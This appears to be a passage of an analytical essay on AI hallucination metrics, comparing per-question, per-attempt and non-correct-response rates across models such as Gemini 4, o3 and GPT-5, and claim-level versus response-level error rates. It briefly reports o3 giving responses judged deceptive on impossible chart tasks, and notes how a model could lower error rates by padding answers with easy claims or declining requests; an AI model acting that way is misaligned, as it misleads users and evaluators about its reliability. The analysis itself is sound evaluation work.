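A model with a low hallucination rate over non-correct responses can also be reliable when it answers. One example is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, announced at the end of September 2026. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported a hallucination rate of 15%, the lowest among leading models, but gave no accuracy figure. Tom's Hardware reported an accuracy of 51%. Argon therefore gave wrong answers to about 7% of all questions (15% of the remaining 49%), or about 13% of the questions it answered.

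Astra's hallucination rate of 51% is 3.4 times Argon's. The ratio falls to 1.8 when hallucinations are counted per attempt, but Argon's rate is lower on every denominator. However, Argon gave 12 fewer correct answers than Astra per 100 questions.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, which has 3,000 questions. At the start of November, Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%, but the top three models by net score were Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon (54), Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46).

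Argon's net score on this version can't be above 46, so with a rate of 4%, its accuracy is at most about 48%. Argon's last two figures in the table below assume this maximum accuracy.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | 46 at most | 54 | 46 |
| Accuracy | 48% at most (arithmetic) | 59% (arithmetic) | 68% |
| Rate over non-correct responses | 4% | 11% | 69% (arithmetic) |
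| Per-question rate (arithmetic) | 2% | 5% | 22% |
| Per-attempt rate (arithmetic) | 4% | 7% | 24% |

Argon's rate is still low when calculated per attempt. An accuracy below 48% would make that rate higher, but it would stay below Carbon's unless Argon's accuracy were below about 34%. That seems unlikely, since Argon got 51% of the questions right on the previous version.

Fable 5.1 gives at least 20 more correct answers per 100 questions than Argon, but also about ten times as many wrong ones. It attempts around 90% of the questions, while Argon gives a clearly right or wrong answer to only about half. Argon's lower error rate per attempt may therefore come partly from skipping the questions it was most likely to get wrong.

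Carbon has the top net score, which combines correct and wrong answers, because it gets far more right than Argon does. Its hallucination rate on the same leaderboard is almost three times Argon's. In another misreading, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate", and the article supports this with Carbon's net score of 54.

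### How the difficulty of the questions enters

Most models scored lower on version 1.1 than on the original. Artificial Analysis explains that it removed questions that had become too easy to separate current models, and warns that the lower scores don't mean the models got worse.

Removing easy questions affects each rate differently. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 10 wrong on a test of 100, and leaves 30 unanswered. The evaluator then removes 40 of the questions the model answered correctly.

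| | All 100 questions | After removing 40 easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / not attempted | 60 / 10 / 30 | 20 / 10 / 30 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 33% |
| Net score | +50 | +17 |
| Per-question rate | 10% | 17% |
| Per-attempt rate | 14% | 33% |
| Rate over non-correct responses | 25% | 25% |

The model gives the same answers to the remaining questions, but its per-attempt rate more than doubles. A per-attempt rate from a deliberately hard test, such as AA-Omniscience or SimpleQA, therefore doesn't show how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

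Adding questions that a model gets right does not change its rate over non-correct responses, because those questions appear in neither the numerator nor the denominator. This is an advantage when comparing results from an easier test with results from a harder one.

The rate over non-correct responses still depends on the difficulty of the questions that the model does not get right. The invented model from the previous section, with a threshold of 50%, gets 40.5 questions right and 9.5 wrong and leaves the 50 hard ones unanswered, so its rate is 16%. If the evaluator removes the hard questions, no abstentions remain and the rate rises to 100%. A test with more obscure questions can therefore lower a model's rate by giving it more questions to abstain on.

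Version 1.1 seems to have changed more than the number of easy questions. Argon's rate fell from 15% to 4%, and removing questions it had answered correctly cannot explain that drop. Fable 5.1's accuracy rose from 67% to 68%, although removing easy questions should have lowered it. The old version may have had more questions with faulty reference answers, so that models lost points for correct answers. Differences in the models' settings could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, the drop in Argon's rate is not evidence that it became more honest in October.

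Changing the share of questions from each field would also reorder the leaderboard, even if no model's answers changed. In the original results, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, but GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper version, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

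### What the metric is good for

Dividing by non-correct responses is meant to separate a model's tendency to admit ignorance from its knowledge. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark, they described the rate as how often a model guesses "when it lacks the required knowledge".

Suppose that two models answer every question, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 20%. The first model's hallucination rate is 20% and the second's is 80%, whether measured per question or per attempt, which makes the more knowledgeable model look far more careful. But because neither model ever declines to answer, the rate over non-correct responses is 100% for both. This last rate is more useful for judging whether a model will admit that it has no answer.

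Some evidence suggests that the metric measures something other than knowledge. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models whose size is public, larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate in the paper despite its 16% accuracy. The researchers suggest that such a model may work well with search tools, since it can identify which questions to look up. In that role, its tendency to decline would matter more than its high per-attempt rate, although more than half of the answers it gave without searching would still be wrong.

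But the metric still partly depends on how much the model knows. It counts every wrong answer as avoidable, though a model cannot predict which of its answers will be wrong. Even if a model answers only when it is 90% sure, and its confidence is accurate, about one in ten answers at that level will be wrong. The metric counts those errors the same as wild guesses.

Learning new facts can also raise the rate. Suppose a model gets 40 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 50. Its rate is 17%, because it answered 10 of the 60 questions it didn't get right. After further training, it correctly answers 30 of the questions it used to decline, and nothing else changes. It now has 70 right, 10 wrong and 20 declined, so its rate doubles to 33% even though it makes no new errors. Its per-question rate is still 10%, and its per-attempt rate falls from 20% to 12.5%.

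As a model becomes more accurate, a few answers can move its rate over non-correct responses more, because there are fewer such responses. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65% and a net score of 43 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. In September, its successor, Fable 5.1, had an accuracy of 67% and the same net score, which means about two more correct answers and two more wrong ones per 100 questions. The per-attempt rate hardly changed, from 25% to 26%, but the rate over non-correct responses, calculated from these scores, rose from about 63% to about 73%. Because the published scores are whole numbers, the true rise could be anywhere from 2 to 18 percentage points.

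## How reasoning models gain accuracy and fabrication together

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, correct and wrong answers both rose by about two per 100 questions. The same pattern appeared on a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. Both are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model works on many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results.

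OpenAI compared the two models with o1, an earlier reasoning model, on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, an in-house test of questions about people. None of the models could search the web.

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

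OpenAI explained the doubled hallucination rate on PersonQA by saying that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. If PersonQA answers are short, like SimpleQA's, this mostly means that o3 answered more of the questions. OpenAI added that the effect looked minor on SimpleQA and that the cause needed more research.

Little is known about PersonQA. The software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of the test. Outsiders can't rerun it without the questions.

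### What the 33% is a share of

OpenAI described the hallucination rate only as "checking how often the model hallucinated", without specifying the denominator. The 33% could be a share of all questions or only of those o3 answered. Adding the rate to the accuracy doesn't show which, because the sum can't exceed 100% under either definition.

The attempt rate is calculated differently in each case. If the hallucination rate is per question, the attempt rate is accuracy plus hallucination rate, which for o1 is 47% + 16% = 63%. If it is per attempt, 84% of o1's answers were correct. Those correct answers make up 47% of all questions, so the attempt rate is 47% / 0.84, or about 56%. In the figures below, the published rates appear once under each reading, and the rest are calculated.

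| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the published rate is per question** | | | |
| Attempt rate | 63% | 92% | 84% |
| Per-question rate (published) | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Per-attempt rate | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| **If the published rate is per attempt** | | | |
| Attempt rate | 56% | 88% | 69% |
| Per-question rate | 9% | 29% | 33% |
| Per-attempt rate (published) | 16% | 33% | 48% |

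If the hallucination rates are shares of all questions, much of the doubling from o1 to o3 comes from o3 answering more often, and its error rate per attempt is only 1.4 times o1's. If they are shares of attempted questions, the error rate per attempt doubles, and the number of wrong answers per 100 questions more than triples.

Either way, o3 answered about 30 more questions per 100 than o1 and gave more correct answers, but a larger share of its answers was wrong. Someone relying on a single answer was therefore worse off with o3 than with o1, though perhaps by less than the headline figures suggested.

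The choice matters less on SimpleQA, where all three models answered most of the questions. On the per-question reading, o1 attempted 91%, o3 100% and o4-mini 99%, and their per-attempt rates were 48%, 51% and 80%. o3's attempt rate could therefore exceed o1's by at most 9 percentage points, which may be why the effect looked minor. On the per-attempt reading, o1 attempted 84%, which left o3 somewhat more room to answer more.

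### Which reading OpenAI's other documents support

Most of the evidence favours the per-question reading. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published three months later, defines the hallucination rate for the same two tests as "did the model answer the question incorrectly", which suggests a share of all questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists a 26% hallucination rate on SimpleQA for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small reasoning model from August 2025. Kalai and colleagues later broke the same result down into 22% correct, 26% wrong and 52% not attempted. The 26% is therefore a share of all questions. Of the questions it attempted, the model got 54% wrong.

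OpenAI introduces both tests as measuring accuracy on "attempted answers", but this is weak evidence that the rates are per attempted answer. OpenAI uses the same words for SimpleQA in the GPT-5 card, where the published rate is clearly per question.

The PersonQA figures for o4-mini are harder to explain. In April, its accuracy was 36% and its hallucination rate was 48%. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, which OpenAI published in August 2025, reports 35.6% and 36.1%, with the hallucination rate defined as in the ChatGPT agent card. If both hallucination rates are per question, o4-mini's attempt rate fell from 84% to 72% in four months with almost no change in accuracy. If April's rate was per attempt and August's per question, hardly anything changed, because hallucinating on 36.1% of questions means hallucinating on 50% of attempts, close to April's 48%.

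The second explanation is simpler and is the best evidence for the per-attempt reading of the April PersonQA figures. But the per-question definition is the only one OpenAI spelled out for this test in either later document, and the same name and layout suggest it used that definition all along. The per-question reading seems more likely, but the question remains open for PersonQA.

A published score can also change even when its definition doesn't. OpenAI (2025) reported o1's PersonQA accuracy as 55% and its hallucination rate as 20% in the February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5. In April, it reported 47% and 16%, and noted that its comparison figures came from the latest versions of live models, which could differ from those it tested at launch.

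o3's accuracy was 4 points higher than o1's February figure and 12 points higher than its April figure. Its hallucination rate was 1.65 times o1's February rate and double the April rate. If these hallucination rates are shares of all questions, the per-attempt comparison changes less, with o1 wrong in 27% of its attempts in February and 25% in April, compared with 36% for o3.

o3's own SimpleQA accuracy moved from 49% in April to 54% in August. The two-point difference between o1 and o3 on that test is smaller than this change in a single model, so it is weak evidence that o3 knew more.

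### What could have changed between o1 and o3

On the per-question reading, o1 answered 47 of every 100 PersonQA questions correctly and 16 wrongly, and left 37 unanswered. o3 answered 59 correctly and 33 wrongly, and left 8 unanswered. o3 may have known more facts or answered when less confident. It may also have been worse at recalling facts that o1 got right, for example because a long chain of thought led it away from a correct first answer.

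More knowledge alone can't explain the results, because it wouldn't add 17 wrong answers. But very different combinations of the three changes could produce the same totals. Each column below shows one hypothetical combination that would turn o1's totals into o3's.

| Grade for o1 → grade for o3 | Lower threshold only | New facts, worse recall | New facts, bad guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct → correct | 47 | 30 | 47 |
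| Correct → wrong | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Wrong → correct | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong → wrong | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Not attempted → correct | 12 | 29 | 0 |
| Not attempted → wrong | 17 | 0 | 29 |
| Not attempted → not attempted | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total correct for o3** | **59** | **59** | **59** |
| **Total wrong for o3** | **33** | **33** | **33** |

If only the threshold for answering is lower, o3 repeats all of o1's answers and adds 29 more, 12 of them right. In the middle column, all 29 added answers are right, but o3 gets 17 questions wrong that o1 got right. In the last column, o3 corrects 12 of o1's errors, but all 29 added answers are wrong. An evaluator who saw only the totals couldn't tell whether 41%, 100% or 0% of the added answers were right.

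The totals establish that o3 answered at least 29 of the 37 questions o1 left unanswered, because o3 skipped only 8. The lower-threshold column is also plausible as a rough account, since o1 was right on 75% of the questions it answered and one would expect a lower success rate on those it skipped. The true account is probably a mixture.

Comparing both models' results question by question would help narrow down the cause. Many changes from correct to wrong would suggest worse recall, and many from wrong to correct would suggest new knowledge or better reasoning. Changes from unanswered to wrong would suggest a lower threshold for answering.

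When o1 leaves a question unanswered and o3 gets it right, the reason is ambiguous, since o1 may have been able to produce the answer but had too little confidence to give it. Evaluators could check by telling o1 to guess on those questions. If it got about as many right as o3, the change could be explained without assuming that o3 has more knowledge.

They would also have to run each model several times, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Some answers would change even between two runs of o1, so only changes beyond that level would be evidence of a difference between the models.

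Because PersonQA asks about people, o1 may also have refused to answer some of its 37 unanswered questions to protect privacy. Checking whether o3 refused fewer questions for that reason would require reading the responses.

### Why o4-mini is a different case

A lower threshold for answering can't by itself explain o4-mini's results. On the per-question reading, it answered 21 more PersonQA questions per 100 than o1 but got 11 fewer right. If it had o1's knowledge and merely answered more readily, it would have kept o1's correct answers and added some. Instead, it must have missed at least 11 questions per 100 that o1 got right. The per-attempt reading leads to the same conclusion, with 13 more answers and 11 fewer correct ones.

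OpenAI said this result was expected because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. Small size is a good explanation for the low accuracy but a poor one for the high attempt rate, since a model that knows little could instead decline to answer more often.

An earlier small reasoning model, o3-mini, did just that. OpenAI (2025) published its PersonQA results in its system card in January 2025. The table below puts them beside results from the later cards. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, assuming that all of those rates are per question.

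| Model (date of results) | Reasoning model? | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Attempt rate | Per-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (January 2025) | No | 28% | 52% | 81% | 65% |
| o1-mini (January 2025) | Yes | 20% | 27% | 47% | 58% |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | Yes | 22% | 15% | 37% | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | No | 78% | 19% | 97% | 20% |
| o1 (April 2025) | Yes | 47% | 16% | 63% | 25% |
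| o3 (April 2025) | Yes | 59% | 33% | 92% | 36% |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | Yes | 36% | 48% | 84% | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Yes | 30% | 49% | 79% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | Yes | 16% | 53% | 69% | 77% |

(OpenAI's January table labels the first model GPT-4o-mini, but the accompanying text calls it GPT-4o, and the figures match those OpenAI gave for GPT-4o a month later.)

o3-mini had a lower hallucination rate than o1 even though it got less than half as many questions right, because it answered only 37% of them. It also improved on o1-mini in both respects, with slightly more correct answers and about half as many wrong ones. o4-mini then answered more than twice as many questions as o3-mini. It got 14 more right per 100 and 33 more wrong. These figures come from different cards, and OpenAI's results for a single model can shift by several points, but a difference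 this large is unlikely to be drift alone.

In the table, GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, attempted far more questions than the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, so the table doesn't support the idea that reasoning models always answer more. This also holds if the January rates are per attempt, which would make the attempt rates about 60% for GPT-4o, 27% for o1-mini and 25% for o3-mini.

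Answering more questions doesn't have to mean more fabrication either. The harm comes when a model lacks the facts and answers anyway. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest and most knowledgeable model at the time, answered nearly every question and was wrong in only about a fifth of its attempts. OpenAI found that o3 with web browsing did even better on PersonQA, with 96.6% accuracy and a 2.4% hallucination rate, which means it attempted 99% of the questions.

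### A small reasoning model that abstains

gpt-5-thinking-mini is OpenAI's successor to o4-mini, and it also learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues compared the two on SimpleQA. The first three rows below are the published results, and the rest is arithmetic.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong (per-question rate) | 26% | 75% |
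| Not attempted | 52% | 1% |
| Per-attempt rate | 54% | 76% |
| Rate over non-correct responses | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it hallucinates 2.9 times as often per question, 1.4 times as often per attempt and 3 times as often over non-correct responses. If both models knew the same facts, only about 2 of the 51 additional answers that o4-mini gave per 100 questions were right.

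The results of gpt-5-thinking-mini (called GPT-5-mini by developers) when told to guess suggest that most of the difference comes from how confident a model must be before it answers. Reasoning training therefore doesn't make a model answer every question.

Other SimpleQA results from the same generation of models support this. According to OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking-nano, an even smaller reasoning model, got 11% of the questions right, got 31% wrong and declined the other 58%, so 74% of its attempts were wrong. Like Claude Haiku 4.5 on AA-Omniscience, it declined often but was unreliable when it answered.

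The larger gpt-5-thinking gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than gpt-5-main, the faster model that answers without extended reasoning. It got 55% right and 40% wrong, while gpt-5-main got 46% right and 47% wrong. Their attempt rates were almost equal, at 95% and 93%, so gpt-5-thinking was wrong in 42% of its attempts and gpt-5-main in 51%. Because these are two separate models, something other than reasoning could account for part of the gap. Still, the result differs from the change between o1 and o3, where correct and wrong answers both increased.

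### Controlled comparisons of reasoning training

Differences between commercial models are hard to attribute to reasoning because developers change many things at once. Researchers have more control when they compare the same model before and after reasoning training.

*AbstentionBench* includes two such pairs. Each compares a reasoning model with its underlying instruction-tuned model, which was trained to follow requests but didn't have the additional reasoning training. One reasoning model is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its R1 model, and the other is s1.1, which has 32 billion parameters. The two models in each pair start with much the same knowledge, which isn't true of o1 and o3.

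The tests mix answerable questions with questions that call for abstention. For the second kind, the main measure is abstention recall, the share of those questions that a model declines to answer. The reasoning versions had lower recall than the models they came from, with abstention falling by the 24% average mentioned earlier. Reasoning training had raised accuracy on the answerable questions, so failed training doesn't explain the drop.

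The researchers also varied how long s1.1 reasoned before answering problems from four reasoning datasets. With more reasoning, its accuracy rose and its abstention recall fell. This is close to comparing one model with and without reasoning. The model's parameters stayed the same, so new knowledge can't explain the changes. The results also suggest that long reasoning can discourage abstention as the model answers, in addition to any effect of training.

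A separate result in *AbstentionBench* suggests that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also reduces abstention. This training stage rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. The result fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues that giving credit only for correct answers encourages guessing.

Later work mostly agrees. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) cites a study by Song, Shi and Zhao, along with *AbstentionBench*, as evidence that reasoning models are weaker at abstaining. It also finds that these models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to express this by declining. If that is right, their weaker abstention is better described as a lower threshold for answering than as worse knowledge.

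*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) extended the comparison to seven reasoning models and two benchmarks. Models got credit for answering answerable questions correctly and for declining unanswerable ones. The reasoning models tended to do worse on the unanswerable questions, although their chains of thought there were at least as long. The researchers compared these models with their instruction-tuned versions and attributed the gap to the reasoning training.

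But the same researchers reversed part of the effect with further training. They rewarded four small reasoning models, three with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, for reasoning efficiently, and abstention improved. This fits the s1.1 experiment, in which more reasoning went with less abstention, and it means the reward matters at least as much as whether a model reasons.

The results of OpenAI's training of gpt-5-thinking support the same conclusion. OpenAI gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as ones with a broken tool or a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In one test, OpenAI asked questions about charts after removing the charts. It classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% of gpt-5-thinking's. On *AbstentionBench*, recall rose from 44% for o3 to 53% for gpt-5-thinking, but the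 newer model still answered nearly half of the questions it should have declined.

As with SimpleQA, it is uncertain how far any of this applies to PersonQA, because spotting a missing number in a mathematics problem is a different task from judging whether a remembered birthplace is right. gpt-5-thinking did decline to answer slightly more often than o3 on both *AbstentionBench* and SimpleQA, but two models are too few to establish a link.

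A more direct test would be to run a closed-book benchmark on one model at several reasoning levels and publish the shares of correct, wrong and unanswered questions at each. The gpt-oss models would suit this test because users can set their reasoning to low, medium or high. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* has results at all three levels for mathematics, coding and health questions, but only one SimpleQA result and one PersonQA result for each model.

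## How the number of claims changes the error rate of a response

On short factual questions, a model makes more claims mainly by answering more questions, as o3 did. When answers are several sentences long, two models can both answer every request but make different numbers of claims.

Developers publish two error rates for responses that contain several claims. The claim-level error rate is the share of claims that are false. The response-level error rate is the share of responses that contain at least one false claim. Suppose a model writes 10 responses with 10 claims each, and 5 of the 100 claims are false. The claim-level rate is 5%. The response-level rate is 50% if the false claims are in five different responses, but only 10% if they are all in the same one.

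### How a grader finds and checks claims

For both rates, a language model usually splits the responses into claims and checks each claim. OpenAI used o3 to grade GPT-5's biographies and other long answers, and published the prompts it used.

In the first step, o3 lists every factual claim relevant to the question, each as a sentence that makes sense by itself. It leaves out fiction and lists a repeated claim only once. In the prompt's example, two sentences about Barack Obama yield six claims, including that he is an American politician, is an attorney and belongs to the Democratic Party. In the second step, another instance of o3 receives the claims in batches of 10. It can search the web up to three times per claim and marks each one true, false or unsure. It also receives the original answer, so that it can disregard any error the first instance introduced when rewording a claim.

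The claim-level rate depends on how finely the grader splits the text. If the grader had merged the six Obama claims into four, one false claim would give a rate of 25% instead of 17%. The response-level rate would not change.

The grader's mistakes affect the response-level rate more than the claim-level rate. If the grader wrongly marks 2% of true claims as false, the claim-level rate rises by at most two percentage points, but the grader would wrongly report an error in 18% of fully correct answers with 10 claims and 64% of those with 50.

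The size of this problem in practice is uncertain. In a separate test on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI had people check claims that its grader had extracted, and the people agreed with the grader's verdict 75% of the time. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

### From claims to responses

If each claim in a response is false with probability *p*, it is true with probability 1 − *p*. If the claims are also independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, all *n* of them are true with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The response therefore contains at least one error with probability

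1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to three claim-level rates.

| Claims per response | 2% of claims false | 5% of claims false | 10% of claims false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 88% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% | 99.5% |

While errors are rare, the response-level rate grows almost in proportion to the number of claims, but it flattens out as it approaches 100%. The flattening also makes improvements in long answers harder to see. With 50 claims per response, halving the claim-level rate from 10% to 5% lowers the response-level rate only from 99.5% to 92%.

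### GPT-5.5 and the 3% improvement

A model's claims can become much more reliable while its responses contain errors almost as often as before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives an example from April 2026. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributed the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

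"23% more likely to be correct" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means the share of correct claims grew by a factor of 1.23, which is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct. If 70% were correct before, 86% would be correct now, and the share of false claims would have fallen by more than half, from 30% to 14%.

OpenAI may instead have meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false. It used that wording when it announced GPT-5.4, saying that the model's claims on prompts of this kind were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's. The invented figures below are based on this second meaning.

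| | Older model | Newer model, same number of claims | Newer model, more claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per response | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Claim-level error rate | 10% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Response-level error rate | 65% | 55% | 63% |
| False claims per response | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Correct claims per response | 9.0 | 9.2 | 11.5 |

With 12.5 claims per response, the response-level rate falls from 65% to 63%, a relative drop of 3%, as OpenAI reported. A response contains about as many false claims as before and two or three more correct ones.

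Extra claims explain only part of the gap, as the middle column shows. Even with the same number of claims, a 23% cut in the claim-level rate lowers the response-level rate by only 15%, because many responses contain more than one false claim and removing one still leaves an error.

This second effect could explain the whole gap between GPT-5.4's claim-level and response-level improvements. OpenAI reported that, compared with GPT-5.2, its claims were 33% less likely to be wrong and its responses were 18% less likely to contain any error. If both models made 16 claims per response and the claim-level error rate fell from 10% to 6.7%, the response-level rate would fall from 81% to 67%, or by about 18%.

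Both models making the same large number of claims per response is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.5's result. Starting from the same 10% error rate per claim, both would have to make about 38 claims per response for the improvement in the response error rate to shrink to 3%, and 98% of GPT-5.4's responses would then contain an error. That seems too high, even for conversations chosen because they were prone to errors, so OpenAI is probably right that GPT-5.5 made more claims.

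### What the GPT-5 figures can explain

For GPT-5, OpenAI also published the number of correct claims per response, so readers can check how much the number of claims matters. OpenAI tested the model with web browsing on, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and a grader looked for minor and major errors. The claim-level rate counts both kinds of error, but the response-level rate counts only responses with at least one major error.

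The first three rows below are the results OpenAI published in August 2025, and the other rows are calculated from them. The total number of claims is the number of correct claims divided by the share of claims that were correct. For gpt-5-thinking, this is 7.2 / 0.955, or about 7.5.

| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-level error rate | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
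| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| All claims per response | 7.5 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| False claims per response | 0.34 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 1.01 |
| Response-level rate predicted by the formula | 29% | 70% | 48% | 66% |

OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking with o3 and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o. Both newer models made fewer claims than their predecessors, which by itself would lower the response-level rate. gpt-5-thinking made about 15% fewer claims than o3, which under the formula can lower the rate by at most 15%, but the actual reduction was 78%. If gpt-5-thinking had made as many claims as o3, it would still have had about three quarters fewer responses with a major error, even assuming the full 15% effect.

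Claim volume could matter more for gpt-5-main. It made 16% fewer claims than GPT-4o and had 44% fewer responses with a major error. After the same adjustment for the number of claims, the reduction is about a third. It also gave 13% fewer correct claims per response.

o3 and GPT-4o change places depending on the rate. o3 did very slightly better per claim (12.7% against 12.9%) but worse per response (22.0% against 20.6%). It made 13% more claims than GPT-4o, which is enough to account for the reversal, though differences this small could also be noise.

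### Why the formula predicts too many flawed responses

The formula's predictions are three to six times as high as the published response-level rates, partly because the published rates leave out minor errors. If errors were independent and every response had the average number of claims, the published rates would imply that 14% to 23% of false claims were major. That share is plausible, so leaving out minor errors could explain the whole gap.

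Errors probably also cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name, or relies on an outdated web page, may get several claims in a response wrong for the same reason, but the response still counts only once. This is an inference, because OpenAI didn't report how false claims were distributed across responses. Clustering is also very unlikely to be the whole explanation. If every false claim were major, gpt-5-thinking's flawed responses would have to contain about 7 false claims each on average, but an average response has only 7.5 claims in total.

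Differences in length also make the response-level rate lower than the formula predicts from the average number of claims. Suppose 10% of claims are false, and half of the responses contain 1 claim and the other half 15. Then 10% of the short responses and 79% of the long ones contain an error, so the response-level rate is 45%. For the average of 8 claims, the formula gives 57%.

The formula predicts 58% fewer flawed responses from gpt-5-thinking than from o3, but the actual reduction was 78%. For gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, it predicts a 27% reduction, but the actual figure was 44%. One explanation is that the mix of errors also changed between models, with major errors declining faster than minor ones.

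OpenAI found that GPT-5's responses, when thinking, were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a major factual error. Its announcement, as quoted by TechInformed, left out the word "major" and said they were less likely "to contain a factual error". The share of gpt-5-thinking's responses with an error of any kind could be from 4.8% to 34%. The upper limit is 34% because there were about 34 false claims per 100 responses.

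According to the news site Aigazine, the system card for GPT-5.2 later reported that about 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 7.3% of its responses had a major error. The claim-level rate was about a quarter of the rate in the first test, but the response-level rate was about 50% higher. With 7.5 claims per response, the formula turns a claim-level rate of 1.1% into a response-level rate of 8%, close to the reported 7.3%. This match would make sense if the later claim-level rate also counted only major errors, but OpenAI may have changed the prompts or the grader as well. Either way, the drop from 4.5% to 1.1% isn't evidence that the model improved.

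### Pooling claims or averaging responses

An evaluator can calculate a claim-level rate over many responses by pooling the claims and dividing the number of false ones by the total, or by calculating a rate for each response and averaging those rates. Pooling gives each claim the same weight, so a response with 50 claims counts ten times as much as one with 5, whereas averaging counts the two responses equally.

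Suppose a model writes a short response with 2 claims and a long one with 18, and exactly one of the 20 claims is false.

| | False claim in the short response | False claim in the long response |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the short response | 50% | 0% |
| Error rate of the long response | 0% | 5.6% |
| Pooled claim-level rate | 5% | 5% |
| Average of the two rates | 25% | 2.8% |
| Response-level rate | 50% | 50% |

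The average is nine times as high when the false claim is in the short response, although the pooled rate and the response-level rate don't change. Averaging therefore makes a model look worse than pooling does if it tends to make its errors in short answers, and better if its errors are mostly in long ones.

A model can also lower its pooled rate by adding claims that are easy to get right. If 2 of a response's 10 claims are false, adding 10 true ones cuts its claim-level rate from 20% to 10%. The user still reads both false claims, and the response-level rate doesn't change. Under OpenAI's prompt, the grader lists each claim once, so adding new true claims would lower the rate but repeating them wouldn't.

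Evaluators need a separate rule for responses with no checkable claims. These responses don't affect a pooled rate, but their individual error rates are undefined (zero divided by zero), so an evaluator who averages the rates of individual responses has to leave them out or choose a value for them. A response-level rate usually counts them as free of errors, so a model can lower that rate by declining more requests, without making its other answers more accurate.

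### Which rate suits which reader

The claim-level rate suits someone who wants a single fact from a long answer, because the rest of the answer matters little to them. It is only a rough guide, since the fact they need may be harder to get right than the average claim. Pooling claims is reasonable if they are equally likely to rely on any of them.

The response-level rate is more useful to someone who uses a whole answer, such as a lawyer who puts it into a memo, because one false claim can spoil the memo however many true ones surround it. But the rate has to come from answers of similar length, since a rate measured on answers with 7 claims would be far too low for a memo with 50. If small errors don't matter to the lawyer, a rate that counts only major errors is more useful than one that counts all errors.

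An editor who checks every claim before publishing needs to know how many claims a response contains and how many are false. In the invented GPT-5.5 example, the editor would have 25% more claims to check with the newer model and about the same number of errors to correct.

### What OpenAI has published since

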